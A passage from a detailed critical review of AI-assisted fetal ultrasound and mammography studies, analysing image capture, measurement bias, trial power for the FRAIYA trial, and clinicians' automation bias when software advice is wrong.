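| Spine from the side (sagittal) | 79.1% | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| Kidneys | 80.6% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| Femur | 89.6% | 86.6% | 94.0% |

The assisted scans did worse on all 13 planes. The difference for the four-chamber view alone could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but chance is unlikely to explain worse results on every plane. The percentages for the heart views correspond to 43 fetuses rather than 67, perhaps because the experts scored only normal hearts. If so, the figures don't measure how well the software captured malformed hearts.

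In the assisted scans, sonographers looked through the options for the four-chamber view and chose which image to keep, but the experts accepted only 46.5% of those images. The experts were strict, since they also rejected about a third of the manual images. Even so, the sonographers' review was a weak safeguard, whether they overlooked good images or had none to choose from.

Day and colleagues favour the second explanation. After the trial, they ran the saved images through a new model trained to predict image quality. It selected nine images for each plane by quality, with a small bonus for images that differed from those already selected, because the top nine would otherwise have been nearly identical. The acceptable share rose to 69.8% for the four-chamber view and 56.7% for the coronal spine, about the same as in manual scans, so the recordings must already have contained good frames.

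The later test changed both the software and the person choosing the images. An experienced research sonographer made the new selections, whereas 29 sonographers who had just learned to use the system made the original ones. Some of the improvement may be due to her. Having her also choose from the original nine images would have separated the two effects. With the new model, five planes, including the left outflow tract, were still significantly worse than in manual scans.

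Poor saved images did not necessarily harm diagnosis in the trial, because the sonographers had watched the whole scan live. Such images matter more to people who check the scan afterwards. Day and colleagues, for example, later showed clips from these recordings to remote experts.

### Automatic capture in two other studies

The London group knew from a pilot study that capture was a problem. In *Exploring a new paradigm for the fetal anomaly ultrasound scan*, Matthew, Skelton and colleagues (2021) tested an earlier version of the software on 23 women whose routine scans had raised no concerns. The software saved a satisfactory image for 73% of the 13 planes, compared with 98% in manual scans. For the four planes used to examine the brain and measure the abdomen and femur, the figure was 93%. Sonographers in the pilot chose from five candidate images per plane. Those in PROMETHEUS had more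 to choose from but were still left with many poor images.

*AI supported fetal echocardiography with quality assessment* (Taksoee-Vester, Mikolaj and colleagues, 2024) is a Danish study of software that selected heart images by a quality score. The researchers recorded 100 routine scans at two hospitals and compared the software's choices with the images that the clinicians had saved. Sonographers and fetal medicine experts judged 192 pairs without knowing which image the software had chosen. They rated the two images equal in 44.8% of their votes, preferred the clinician's in 36.5% and preferred the software's in 18.7%.

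The clinicians' advantage was greatest when image quality was low, which is also when a sonographer most needs help. One reason is that clinicians centre the heart before they save an image, but the software had to choose from frames that nobody had prepared. Software that captures images in the background may always have this disadvantage unless it prompts the sonographer to improve the view.

In 31% of the Danish scans, the software automatically saved a view of the aortic arch when the clinician had not. The local protocol did not require that view, but a later reviewer might find it useful.

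### A precise measurement that may be wrong

A sonographer measures a few chosen images, but the software measured the fetus in every suitable frame and combined the results. Venturini, Budd and colleagues (2025), in *Whole examination AI estimation of fetal biometrics from 20-week ultrasound scans*, describe the method. It treats each measurement m as coming from a mixture of two distributions:

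m ~ P × Normal(μ, σ²) + (1 − P) × Uniform(a, b)

The first part represents valid measurements, which cluster around the true size μ with a spread of σ. The second represents mistakes, such as a frame showing both femurs, and these could give almost any value between a and b. P is the share of measurements that are valid, and its best fit for the femur was 0.79. A measurement far from the rest is probably a mistake, so it has little influence on the result.

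The estimate starts at the average size for the stage of pregnancy, with a wide margin of error, and changes as more frames are measured. In one example, three seconds of scanning produced 83 femur measurements and shifted the estimate from 34 mm to 36 mm. If only a few frames are usable, the estimate for an unusually small fetus will be too close to the average.

On single frames, the software agreed with sonographers less well than sonographers agree with one another, and its errors exceeded 20% in 1.5% of cases. Combining frames compensated for this. When 15 fetuses had their heads measured in two scans on the same day, the software's results varied by 1.23%, compared with 2.75% for human measurements in an earlier study.

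Consistent measurements can still be inaccurate. In PROMETHEUS, the software's head circumferences were on average 4.94 mm larger than the sonographers'. The average difference had been only −0.30 mm on the 1,457 recordings that Venturini and colleagues used for testing. The trial used a newer ultrasound machine and scanned fetuses that were about five weeks older, and either could have caused the shift. No independent measurement exists to show whether the software or the sonographers were closer to the truth.

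Combining more frames reduces errors that vary from frame to frame, but not errors that all the frames share. If the software was at fault, a sonographer would have seen a head circumference about 5 mm too large beside a narrow margin of error, with nothing on the screen to indicate a problem. The sonographers in the trial had no chance to correct it, because the protocol did not allow them to take their own measurements.

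Sonographers may often want to correct automatic measurements. The review *Applications of Advanced Ultrasound Technology in Obstetrics* reports that in an earlier study of automatic measurement on frozen images, about two-thirds of head and femur measurements needed no manual adjustment, but more than 80% of abdominal measurements did.

An error of 5 mm would rarely change a woman's care by itself. In the pilot, two sonographers' head measurements differed by 5.37 mm on average, which Matthew and colleagues considered too small to affect routine management. But a shared software error would shift every fetus's measurement in the same direction, whereas differences between individual sonographers partly cancel out across a department. Day and colleagues point out that subtracting the average difference would be easy. However, a department would first have to discover the difference, and might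 have to check again whenever it changed machines.

### How much time and effort the software saved

The median scan took 11.4 minutes with the software and 19.7 without it. Reporting, including image review, took about four minutes either way. The time saving is the trial's clearest result, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.4 to 11.1 minutes for the average difference.

An ordinary clinic would probably save less time. Sonographers working by hand in the trial had to take each measurement three times, but Day and colleagues acknowledge that many normally take it only once. In the pilot's manual scans, the picture was frozen for 38.8% of the time while the sonographer measured or saved an image, compared with about 19.5% in 782 recordings of routine scans. If the software eliminated all the frozen time from a 20-minute routine scan, it would save about four minutes, rather than the eight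 that the pilot's share would imply.

The sonographers also found assisted scanning less demanding. Their median score on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that includes mental effort, time pressure and frustration, was 35.2 with the software and 46.5 without it. They knew which method they were using, and people who volunteer to try a new tool may rate it more favourably. But they had used the software for only a few scans, and more practice might have lowered the score further.

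### Does automation free attention or erode skill?

Matthew and colleagues, in London, suggested that saving time on repetitive tasks could leave sonographers more attention for finding malformations. Their direct evidence was a survey of the pilot's two scanning sonographers, who were also joint first authors on the paper. Both agreed that the software made it easier to concentrate on interpretation. Nine of the PROMETHEUS researchers co-founded and own shares in Fraiya, which aims to sell this kind of tool.

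PROMETHEUS was a better test of the idea. The lower workload scores support the claim that automation makes scanning easier, but the trial found no clear evidence that sonographers then detect more. They also didn't use the saved time to look longer at the fetus. They could take up to 30 minutes but typically finished in 11.4. Allegretto's *AI speeds up fetal ultrasound scan times* quotes a statement in which Day hoped that the saved time would go towards patient care, which will depend on whether managers shorten appointments.

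In a 2026 *Danish Medical Journal* critique of automation in obstetrics, Fournel and colleagues doubt that such tasks are merely a distraction. They argue that clinicians may need some time-consuming work to develop their skills, and that clinicians lose skills they do not practise. This is plausible for fetal measurement. To measure a head properly, a sonographer has to find the correct plane and identify landmarks in the brain, so she may notice an abnormality while measuring.

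The critique also objects to relying on clinicians to catch machines' errors. It cites studies in which airline pilots' minds wandered more as automation increased, and the view of Stephen Casner, who ran some of those studies, that the computer should monitor the person instead. PROMETHEUS combined the two arrangements. The sonographer examined the fetus herself while the software recorded, and afterwards she had to catch the software's errors at the review stage. The poor quality of the images she approved partly supports the critique.

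Fournel and colleagues do not use that result. They cite the pilot's 73% as proof that software errors can go unnoticed, although the pilot's sonographers could see from coloured lights which planes the software had failed to capture. They also do not discuss PROMETHEUS, which makes a very large loss of detection unlikely. Two of them, Aasa Feragen and Martin Tolsgaard, are not opponents of the technology, since they helped develop the Danish capture software and declare financial support from, or an interest in, the company Prenaital.

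Fournel and colleagues' evidence on skill loss comes from outside prenatal ultrasound, including aviation, essay writing and colonoscopy. But in the prenatal research they cite, trainees with automated support reached the required scanning standard in fewer training cycles, and operators' performance in ultrasound screening also improved. They present this as evidence about training, and an experienced sonographer who stops measuring by hand could still get worse at it.

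Day and colleagues share the concern about skills and suggest that sonographers continue to do some scans manually. They are more confident about automation bias, calling their findings "reassuring" on whether it leads sonographers to overlook anomalies. That reassurance is limited, because the trial could have missed a loss of almost 19 percentage points in sensitivity for heart defects. The trial provides even less evidence about the hands, feet and bladder, which sonographers had to check under the protocol but for which the software showed no progress bar. Only two fetuses had a confirmed abnormality outside the heart, and both methods detected each of them.

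Each sonographer performed at most three scans, all on one day, so PROMETHEUS could not detect any loss of skill. To test for it, researchers would need to compare sonographers' manual scans from before and after months of using the software with those of a similar group who had continued to work by hand.

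## Expert review after the scan and the FRAIYA trial

PROMETHEUS recorded video of the assisted scans, whereas UK sonographers normally save only a few still images. Day and colleagues used software to cut short clips of the heart from these recordings and showed them to remote experts. The experts recognised most of the defects that the manual scans had missed, but they also judged about one in six normal hearts to be abnormal. FRAIYA, a much larger trial in NHS hospitals, is now testing expert review together with live assistance, but it could confirm only a large improvement in detection.

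### What a later reviewer can catch

Two specialists check each examination in NHS breast screening, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. Normally, only the sonographer reads an anomaly scan. A second expert could review it later, but watching a whole recording takes about as long as the scan did. Software can shorten the work by selecting clips for the expert to watch or by flagging which scans to review.

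A Dutch audit gives an idea of how much an expert reviewer might find. Van Nisselrooij, Teunissen and colleagues (2020), in *Why are congenital heart defects being missed?*, studied 114 babies born with a severe congenital heart defect and no other abnormality. The anomaly scan had missed the defect in 58 of them, and two experts examined the stored images, which were available for 45 of the missed cases.

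| What the stored images showed | Share of missed cases | What a later reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|
| A visible defect that the sonographer had not recognised | 31% | Recognise it |
| Views too poor to show the defect | 49% | Ask for a repeat scan |
| Good views of a heart that looked normal | 20% | Nothing |

The anomaly scan detected 49.1% of the defects. Detection would have risen to about 65% if a reviewer had recognised every visible defect, and to about 90% if she had also recalled every woman with poor views and the repeat scans had found all of those defects. Both figures are upper limits. Every heart in the audit was abnormal, and a reviewer who sees mostly normal hearts would overlook some defects. She would also have to recall many women with unaffected pregnancies, since experts rejected about a third of the manual four-chamber images in PROMETHEUS. The audit relied mainly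 on saved images, though, and a full recording might show defects that those images did not.

In *Undetected cases after implementation of first‐trimester anomaly scan in low‐risk population*, Bronsgeest, Lust and colleagues (2025) showed two experts a mix of images from 23 fetuses whose major abnormalities had gone undetected at about 13 weeks and 19 normal fetuses, without telling them which were which. The experts noticed something abnormal in only 6 of the 23, and wrongly suspected a problem in 2 of the 19. In 12 of the 23 cases, the sonographer had not saved at least one required view. Reviewers would probably do better with 20-week scans, because the fetus is larger, but not where a view is missing.

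Software that flags scans for review can also fail to assess a scan at all. Saphier and Saphier (2026), in *Retrospective Analysis of AI Alarm Rate in Prenatal Cardiac Screening*, ran BrightHeart's software on 3,925 archived scans by one US specialist. Only 1,858 (47%) had enough footage of the heart for the software to analyse. A department that reviewed only flagged scans would not have looked again at the other 53%. Software that runs during the scan can prompt the sonographer to film a missing view while the woman is still in the room. This is why Lam-Rachlin and colleagues gave their sonographers a completeness check before adding alerts for suspicious findings.

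### Heart clips for remote experts

In the London study, the software selected the nine frames with the highest quality scores for each of five heart planes. It cut a clip from 2.5 seconds before each frame to 2.5 seconds after it, and merged clips that overlapped. A reviewer had at most 45 clips to watch, with a total length of no more than 3 minutes 45 seconds. The sonographers did not have to change how they scanned.

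Day and colleagues studied 24 fetuses with CHD and 24 with normal hearts. Five fetal heart specialists from three hospitals reviewed each fetus twice, once from the clips and once from the still images saved in the manual scan. They could answer "normal", "abnormal" or "uncertain".

The software produced at least one clip of every plane for all 48 fetuses, whereas 7 of the 48 manual scans had no image of the three-vessel and trachea view. These counts don't show whether the clips were good enough to use. The experts' "uncertain" answers are a better guide, because they meant that the images were insufficient for a decision. The published results imply that the experts gave this answer for about 15% of the clip sets and 35% of the sets of still images.

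The table counts "uncertain" as normal. In the last two rows, a fetus counts as positive if either the sonographer or the expert suspected a defect.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original manual scan | 79.2% | 91.7% |
| Experts, still images | 64.2% | 88.3% |
| Experts, clips | 85.8% | 84.2% |
| Manual scan plus experts with still images | 89.2% | 83.3% |
| Manual scan plus experts with clips | 97.5% | 76.7% |

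Experts who saw only still images detected fewer defects than the sonographers who did the scans. With clips, the experts' accuracy did not differ significantly from the sonographers'. The paper's discussion gives the experts' sensitivity with clips as 89.2% or more, but the results table gives 85.8%. The large gain came from combining the two opinions in a way that lets a reviewer add a suspicion but not remove one, so specificity can only stay the same or fall.

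The manual scans had missed five of the 24 affected fetuses. When five experts reviewed these cases, they called the heart abnormal in 22 of 25 readings with clips and 12 of 25 with still images. They also raised false alarms in 18 of 110 readings (16%) of normal hearts that the sonographers had cleared. If "uncertain" readings had also led to a referral, sensitivity with clips would have risen to 99.2%, but specificity would have fallen to 60.0%.

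Day and colleagues think even the higher of these specificities is probably too low for clinical use. They hope training will help, since the experts had none for this task. They also suggest mixing known abnormal cases into the reviewers' work to keep them attentive.

The results are also less precise than reported. The published confidence interval for the manual scan's sensitivity, 70.8% to 86.0%, is based on counting each of the 24 scans once per expert, for a total of 120. An interval based on 24 scans would run from about 58% to 93%.

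### A second opinion or a second scan?

The clips came from the assisted scans, and the still images came from the manual scans, which a different sonographer had performed. Adding the clips to the manual result therefore added a second sonographer's scan as well as an expert's opinion. In a real service, the clips would come from the scan under review.

The second scan may account for much of the improvement. In PROMETHEUS, at least one of the two sonographers suspected a heart defect in 24 of the 26 affected fetuses. Referring every fetus that either sonographer was worried about would have given 92% sensitivity and 92% specificity without a remote expert. The clip study used only some of these fetuses, so its 97.5% and 76.7% are only roughly comparable.

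The still images provide a fairer test of review than the clips because they came from the same manual scan as the result they were checked against. Reviewing them raised sensitivity by 10 points and lowered specificity by about 8. Reviewing clips may help more, but researchers would have to take the clips from the same scans to find out.

### The design of the FRAIYA trial

FRAIYA compares the usual anomaly scan with an AI-assisted workflow. Women in the assisted arm have a scan with FraiyaScan, the commercial successor to the PROMETHEUS prototype, and an expert then reviews the scan with a second tool, FraiyaDetect. The trial aims to recruit 9,566 women and assign half to each arm, according to ISRCTN's *Fetal ultrasound randomised trial of AI-assisted workflow for anomaly detection* (2026). Its two primary outcomes are scan duration and the detection rate of congenital anomalies.

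Phillips describes in *By sonographers, for sonographers* how FraiyaDetect sorts each scan into short clips by body part and gives the reviewer AI diagnostic aids. Automation bias could therefore affect the reviewer. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether she records her own judgment before seeing the software's result.

They also don't explain who decides when the reviewer and the sonographer disagree, only that the department will be told about any missed anomaly. A related survey, *Artificial Intelligence as an Add‐On Instrument in Fetal Ultrasound*, found a strong consensus among ultrasound professionals that the person performing the scan should make the final decision about referral when AI assists.

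Recruitment began on 8 April 2026, about six months later than planned, and should end on 5 April 2027. The trial runs at five hospitals in four NHS trusts. The National Institute for Health and Care Research awarded the trial £1.75 million, according to King's College London's *Spinout team awarded £1.75 million NIHR grant for AI-powered fetal ultrasound trial* (2025). The principal investigator, Reza Razavi, is also co-founder and chief executive of Fraiya, which makes both tools, as King's College London's *King's spinout launches study into AI-assisted ultrasound scans* (2026) reports.

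The researchers changed the registry entry on 5 June 2026, eight weeks after the first woman could enrol. The original detection outcome was a correct diagnosis in the newborn, confirmed by a call to the parents six weeks after birth. The new outcome is the proportion of anomalies identified on ultrasound, checked against a diagnosis after birth or a specialist's confirmation. This is an improvement because it can include pregnancies that end before birth. The researchers also added secondary outcomes, such as referrals, repeat scans and the share of referrals that were justified. They have not updated the entry since and do not appear to have published a full protocol.

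The registered completion date of 30 June 2027 is hard to reconcile with the follow-up period. Each woman takes part for 26 weeks, until her baby is six weeks old, so follow-up of the last recruits would end in early October 2027. Unless the completion date is extended, women who join after the end of December 2026 will not have full follow-up.

### How large an improvement could FRAIYA confirm?

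Each arm should contain about 4,783 women, but only those carrying a fetus with an anomaly count toward the detection rate. King's College London puts congenital abnormalities at roughly 2% of UK pregnancies, which would mean about 96 affected fetuses in each arm. An NIHR research protocol (2023) gives a range of 2% to 5%.

FRAIYA's rate may be lower, because the trial excludes high-risk pregnancies and fetuses with a confirmed anomaly. In the Dutch study by Bronsgeest and colleagues, 0.9% of 127,979 pregnancies with a normal first-trimester scan had a structural anomaly diagnosed by 24 weeks. That figure excludes anomalies that the second scan also missed, so it is a conservative estimate.

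The number of affected fetuses needed in each arm, n, depends on the detection rates in the usual arm (p₁) and the assisted arm (p₂). For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level,

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If usual scanning detects half of the anomalies, the formula gives these results:

| Share of fetuses affected | Affected fetuses per arm | Improvement needed |
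|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 43 | 28 points |
| 2% | 96 | 19 points |
| 5% | 239 | 13 points |

With 2% affected, detection would have to rise from 50% to about 69% to produce a significant result. If usual scanning already detects 70% of anomalies, detection would still have to rise by about 16 percentage points. In the Dutch audit of missed heart defects, recognising every visible defect would also have raised detection by about 16 points. Expert reviewers might therefore recognise every visible anomaly and still not produce a significant result, unless they also recall women whose views were poor.

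The trial has even less power to show an improvement in the detection of heart defects alone. If 0.8% of the fetuses have CHD, each arm will contain about 38 of them, and detection would have to improve by 29 percentage points for the trial to show a difference.

These estimates assume that the researchers will learn of every affected fetus in both arms, which is unlikely. *Routine 36‐week scan* points out that paediatricians examining newborns can miss some internal abnormalities, such as a hole between the ventricles. If a FRAIYA reviewer finds such a hole and a specialist confirms it, it counts as a detection in the assisted arm. The same defect in the usual arm might never be diagnosed, so it would not count as a miss. The researchers could avoid this problem by comparing the number of confirmed anomalies found per woman scanned. But the number of affected fetuses in each arm also varies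 by chance, so the effect would have to be larger for this comparison to detect it. With 2% affected, detection would have to rise from 50% to about 83%.

### What the trial can settle

FRAIYA is large enough to confirm a difference in scan duration of less than half a minute, if scans vary in length as much as the manual scans did in PROMETHEUS. However, this outcome covers only the scan itself. The experts in the clip study took a median of 3.75 minutes to review the heart alone, so reviewing the whole fetus could use up much of the time saved. The economic evaluation will need to include this review time.

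The trial should also show clearly whether referrals rise, because every woman contributes to that comparison. For instance, if specialists saw 3% of the women in the usual arm, FRAIYA would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 4.1%. A false-alarm rate like the 16% in the clip study would be obvious well before the trial ended.

The trial would need further arms testing each tool on its own to separate the effects of live assistance and expert review. With only the current two arms, either tool could be responsible for an improvement in detection. If detection does not improve, review may have offset an increase in anomalies that sonographers missed because of the live software.

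The researchers could partly separate the effect of live assistance from that of expert review by using the diagnosis that each sonographer recorded at the time of the scan, which, according to the original registry entry, they planned to collect. Comparing these first diagnoses between the arms would estimate the effect of live assistance, and the anomalies that only the reviewer found would be the contribution of review. The estimate would be imperfect, because a sonographer may scan differently if she knows that an expert will check her work. Jackie Matthew, Fraiya's co-founder and chief medical officer, told Phillips that she hopes such a safety net will support sonographers, but it could also make them less thorough.

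The registered outcomes include the accuracy of the AI disease-detection models but not how often reviewers override them. The researchers could calculate override rates if they recorded the software's result for each scan, and could get an unassisted baseline by having other experts review the same clips without the AI results. Even then, reviewers would have few of the software's misses to correct, only about ten if it missed 10% of 96 affected fetuses.

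## Wrong software advice in mammography and AI first readings in adult heart ultrasound

A shortage of software misses will limit FRAIYA. Breast-imaging researchers have dealt with this problem by building test sets full of software errors, so they can measure what readers do when software overlooks a cancer. They have also run screening trials more than ten times the size of FRAIYA. Prenatal research also lacks a randomised trial like one in adult heart ultrasound, in which cardiologists corrected first readings without knowing whether software or a person had made them.

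### Ten breast screening readers and 28 software errors

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme to read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with Lunit, a commercial program that scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100. It displayed a mark, or prompt, on any region that scored 10 or more.

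The researchers chose the cases so that the software was wrong on almost half of them, missing the cancer in 14 and raising a false alarm in another 14. It was right on the other 32, of which 26 showed cancer. The errors were the program's own, and the researchers identified them from pathology results or three years of follow-up.

| Software's error | Median reader right, alone | Median reader right, with software |
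|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer (14 cases) | 71% | 39% |
| Raised a false alarm (14 cases) | 21% | 39% |

When the software missed a cancer, the median reader's score fell from about 10 of the 14 cancers to between 5 and 6. The same people read the same images both times, so difficulty cannot explain the drop. Practice cannot explain it either, because it should have helped them in the second round.

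The correct override rate was 39% for both kinds of error, but the software did great harm in one case and some good in the other. This difference is visible only when the results are compared with the unassisted baseline.

The improvement on false alarms is odd, because a prompt on a healthy breast should make a reader more suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one example, a normal mammogram with three prompts that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading it alone, but only two did with the software. Perhaps the low scores reassured them, or they dropped their suspicions about regions without a prompt.

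Readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would raise specificity and lower sensitivity. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, another reader study with an enriched dataset, found that AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%. Without the software, the radiologists in that study were much more inclined to flag a mammogram than the original screening staff had been. The software may therefore have reduced suspicion that the test itself had created.

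The readers' detection rate for the 26 cancers that Lunit marked correctly could help separate these explanations. It would have fallen if readers had become generally reluctant to recall women, but not if they were relying on the prompts. The abstract doesn't report this rate.

Taib and colleagues advise software companies to concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, goes further and credits the readers with "good specificity" on the false alarms. But their median specificity was 39%, so the median reader still wanted to recall about six in ten of these healthy women. Prompts also take time to check. The median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

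### What the readers' eyes did

A fixation is a pause of the gaze on one part of the image. On cancers the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the software and 0.47 without it. On its false alarms, their fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with the software and 0.56 without it. When the software was right, their fixations did not change.

Some reports of these figures are wrong. AuntMinnie links the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, and Hall gives the length of the fixations as 54 and 56 seconds. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, a commentary for radiology trainers, Pesapane writes that readers spent less time on the cases that contained cancer. The study's abstract shows only that they paused less often on those cases.

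Taib and colleagues think the readers searched less thoroughly when the software failed to mark the right area. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* describes two ways a radiologist can overlook a disease. The radiologist may never examine the affected area, which is the error a less thorough search would produce, or may examine it and fail to recognise the disease. Automation bias could cause either error. A reader might stop searching early because nothing is marked, or notice a faint shadow and dismiss it because it is unmarked.

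The drop in fixations supports the first explanation, but it was only 0.03 per second, or less than one fixation in a 25-second reading. The number of cancers found fell by almost half, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it. An average for the whole image cannot show how often this happened. The researchers would need to report whether each reader's gaze landed on the cancer she missed.

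An earlier experiment did examine where readers looked, using twelve radiologists and mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, according to RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*. With AI support, the radiologists spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their overall accuracy improved. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) calls this a more efficient search. It is efficient if the software marks the right area, but a cancer the software does not mark lies in the part of the breast that readers examined less.

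### Planted errors and the effect of experience

In an earlier experiment, published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard classification of breast findings. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the system was simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

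AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the share of mammograms that each group put in the correct category:

| Radiologists | Average experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

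The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch said he was surprised that even very experienced radiologists did worse after bad advice.

Software tends to fail on images that people also find hard, so its natural mistakes make it difficult to separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the image. Researchers can reduce this problem by planting wrong suggestions on easy images too. If Dratsch's team chose the 12 mammograms without regard to difficulty, bad advice probably explains most of the fall in accuracy.

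But the fall does not measure automation bias exactly. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes the images as identical under right and wrong advice, but RSNA describes a design in which 12 mammograms had wrong suggestions and 28 others had right ones. Every reading apparently came with a suggestion, so there is also no unassisted baseline. And because BI-RADS has several categories, a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category. The inexperienced group's score of 19.8% therefore doesn't mean that they copied the wrong suggestion in the other 80% of readings.

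A recent review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, cautions against applying the percentages to ordinary practice because the system was simulated. The system's 30% error rate after the first ten cases was also high. Still, both experiments suggest that experience offers limited protection against wrong advice. Taib's readers had worked for about as long as Dratsch's most experienced group, and both groups were wrong on more than half of the cases where the advice could have led them to miss something or choose the wrong category.

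### More cancers found in population screening

Pesapane writes that US clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection, an older type of software, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the expected benefit. Newer software has performed better in population screening.

The main evidence is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI arm, software scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

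Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026. The detection rates in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*:

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
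| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. AusDoc's headline presents this as a 12% cut, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

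The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval combined, that were found at screening. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed during follow-up. Finding them early may have helped many of these women, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm.

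These results are compatible with the fall from 71% to 39% in Taib's experiment because, as in the AVSD experiment, gains where the software is right can outweigh losses where it is wrong. Suppose the software misses 15% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 points, as in Taib's experiment. Overall sensitivity then falls by 4.8 points. A gain of 5.6 points on the other 85% would make up for this, and a gain of 13.5 points would produce the 6.7-point improvement seen in MASAI. In Taib's test set, the software missed 35% of the cancers, so readers would have needed a gain of about 17 points on the rest to break even.

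Pesapane contrasts Taib's results with another study from the same month, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. He attributes the difference to who was using the software. The mix of cases could explain it just as well, since the software can improve a reader's detection of most cancers but worsen it for a few.

The trial's result is reassuring for a screening programme as a whole, but it does not rule out that the software led radiologists to miss some cancers. The two arms contained different women, so nobody can tell which missed cancers in the AI arm an unaided radiologist would have found. Any woman with cancer who received a low score from the software also had no second reader.

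Radiologists can also benefit from software without seeing its output during the first reading. In ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective study of AI as an independent third reader, two radiologists read each mammogram without the software's result, so the software could not make them less attentive. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, an examination went to a consensus discussion if the software's score was high enough, even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

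### Cancers in examinations that software tagged "normal"

PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in the German screening programme, is one of the few studies to show the software's misses in real practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations in which at least one of the two radiologists used AI support with those in which neither did. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the software.

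The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also raised an alert on the most suspicious ones, but only if the radiologist had first judged the examination unsuspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, but Eisemann and colleagues did not yet know how many of those women had cancer, so the rejections can't be divided into correct and wrongful overrides.

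The "normal" tags are more informative because the software assessed every examination in both groups. Rates calculated from the published counts, without adjustment, show what happened to examinations with this result:

| Software's result was "normal" | AI group (154,891) | Control group (107,164) |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a consensus conference, per 1,000 | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| Recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
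| Biopsied, per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancer found, per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists found 20 cancers among these examinations in the AI group and 25 in the smaller control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The tag may therefore have led them to overlook around 16 cancers, compared with the 204 found after they accepted an alert. This would match the pattern in Taib's experiment, but on a much smaller scale and within a programme that found more cancers overall.

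The evidence for this is weak, though. With only 45 cancers, the difference is at the edge of what chance would produce. The radiologists also chose when to use the AI viewer, which lacked some tools that help with suspicious images. If they switched to their usual viewer when an examination tagged "normal" looked worrying, they would have moved cancers into the control group. If the tag had made radiologists careless, one would also expect the AI group to send fewer of these examinations to a consensus conference, but it did not.

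Reading times are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They may have read the tagged examinations faster because they trusted the tag, but the software also tags the images that are easiest to read. The study could not measure reading times in the control group.

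### Heart function estimates from an unknown source

Mammography readers in these studies knew which advice came from software. In the EchoNet-RCT trial, reported in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), cardiologists were not told whether a first reading came from AI or a sonographer. The readings were of left ventricular ejection fraction, the percentage of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves it with each beat. Doctors use it to decide, for example, whether a patient should have an implanted defibrillator.

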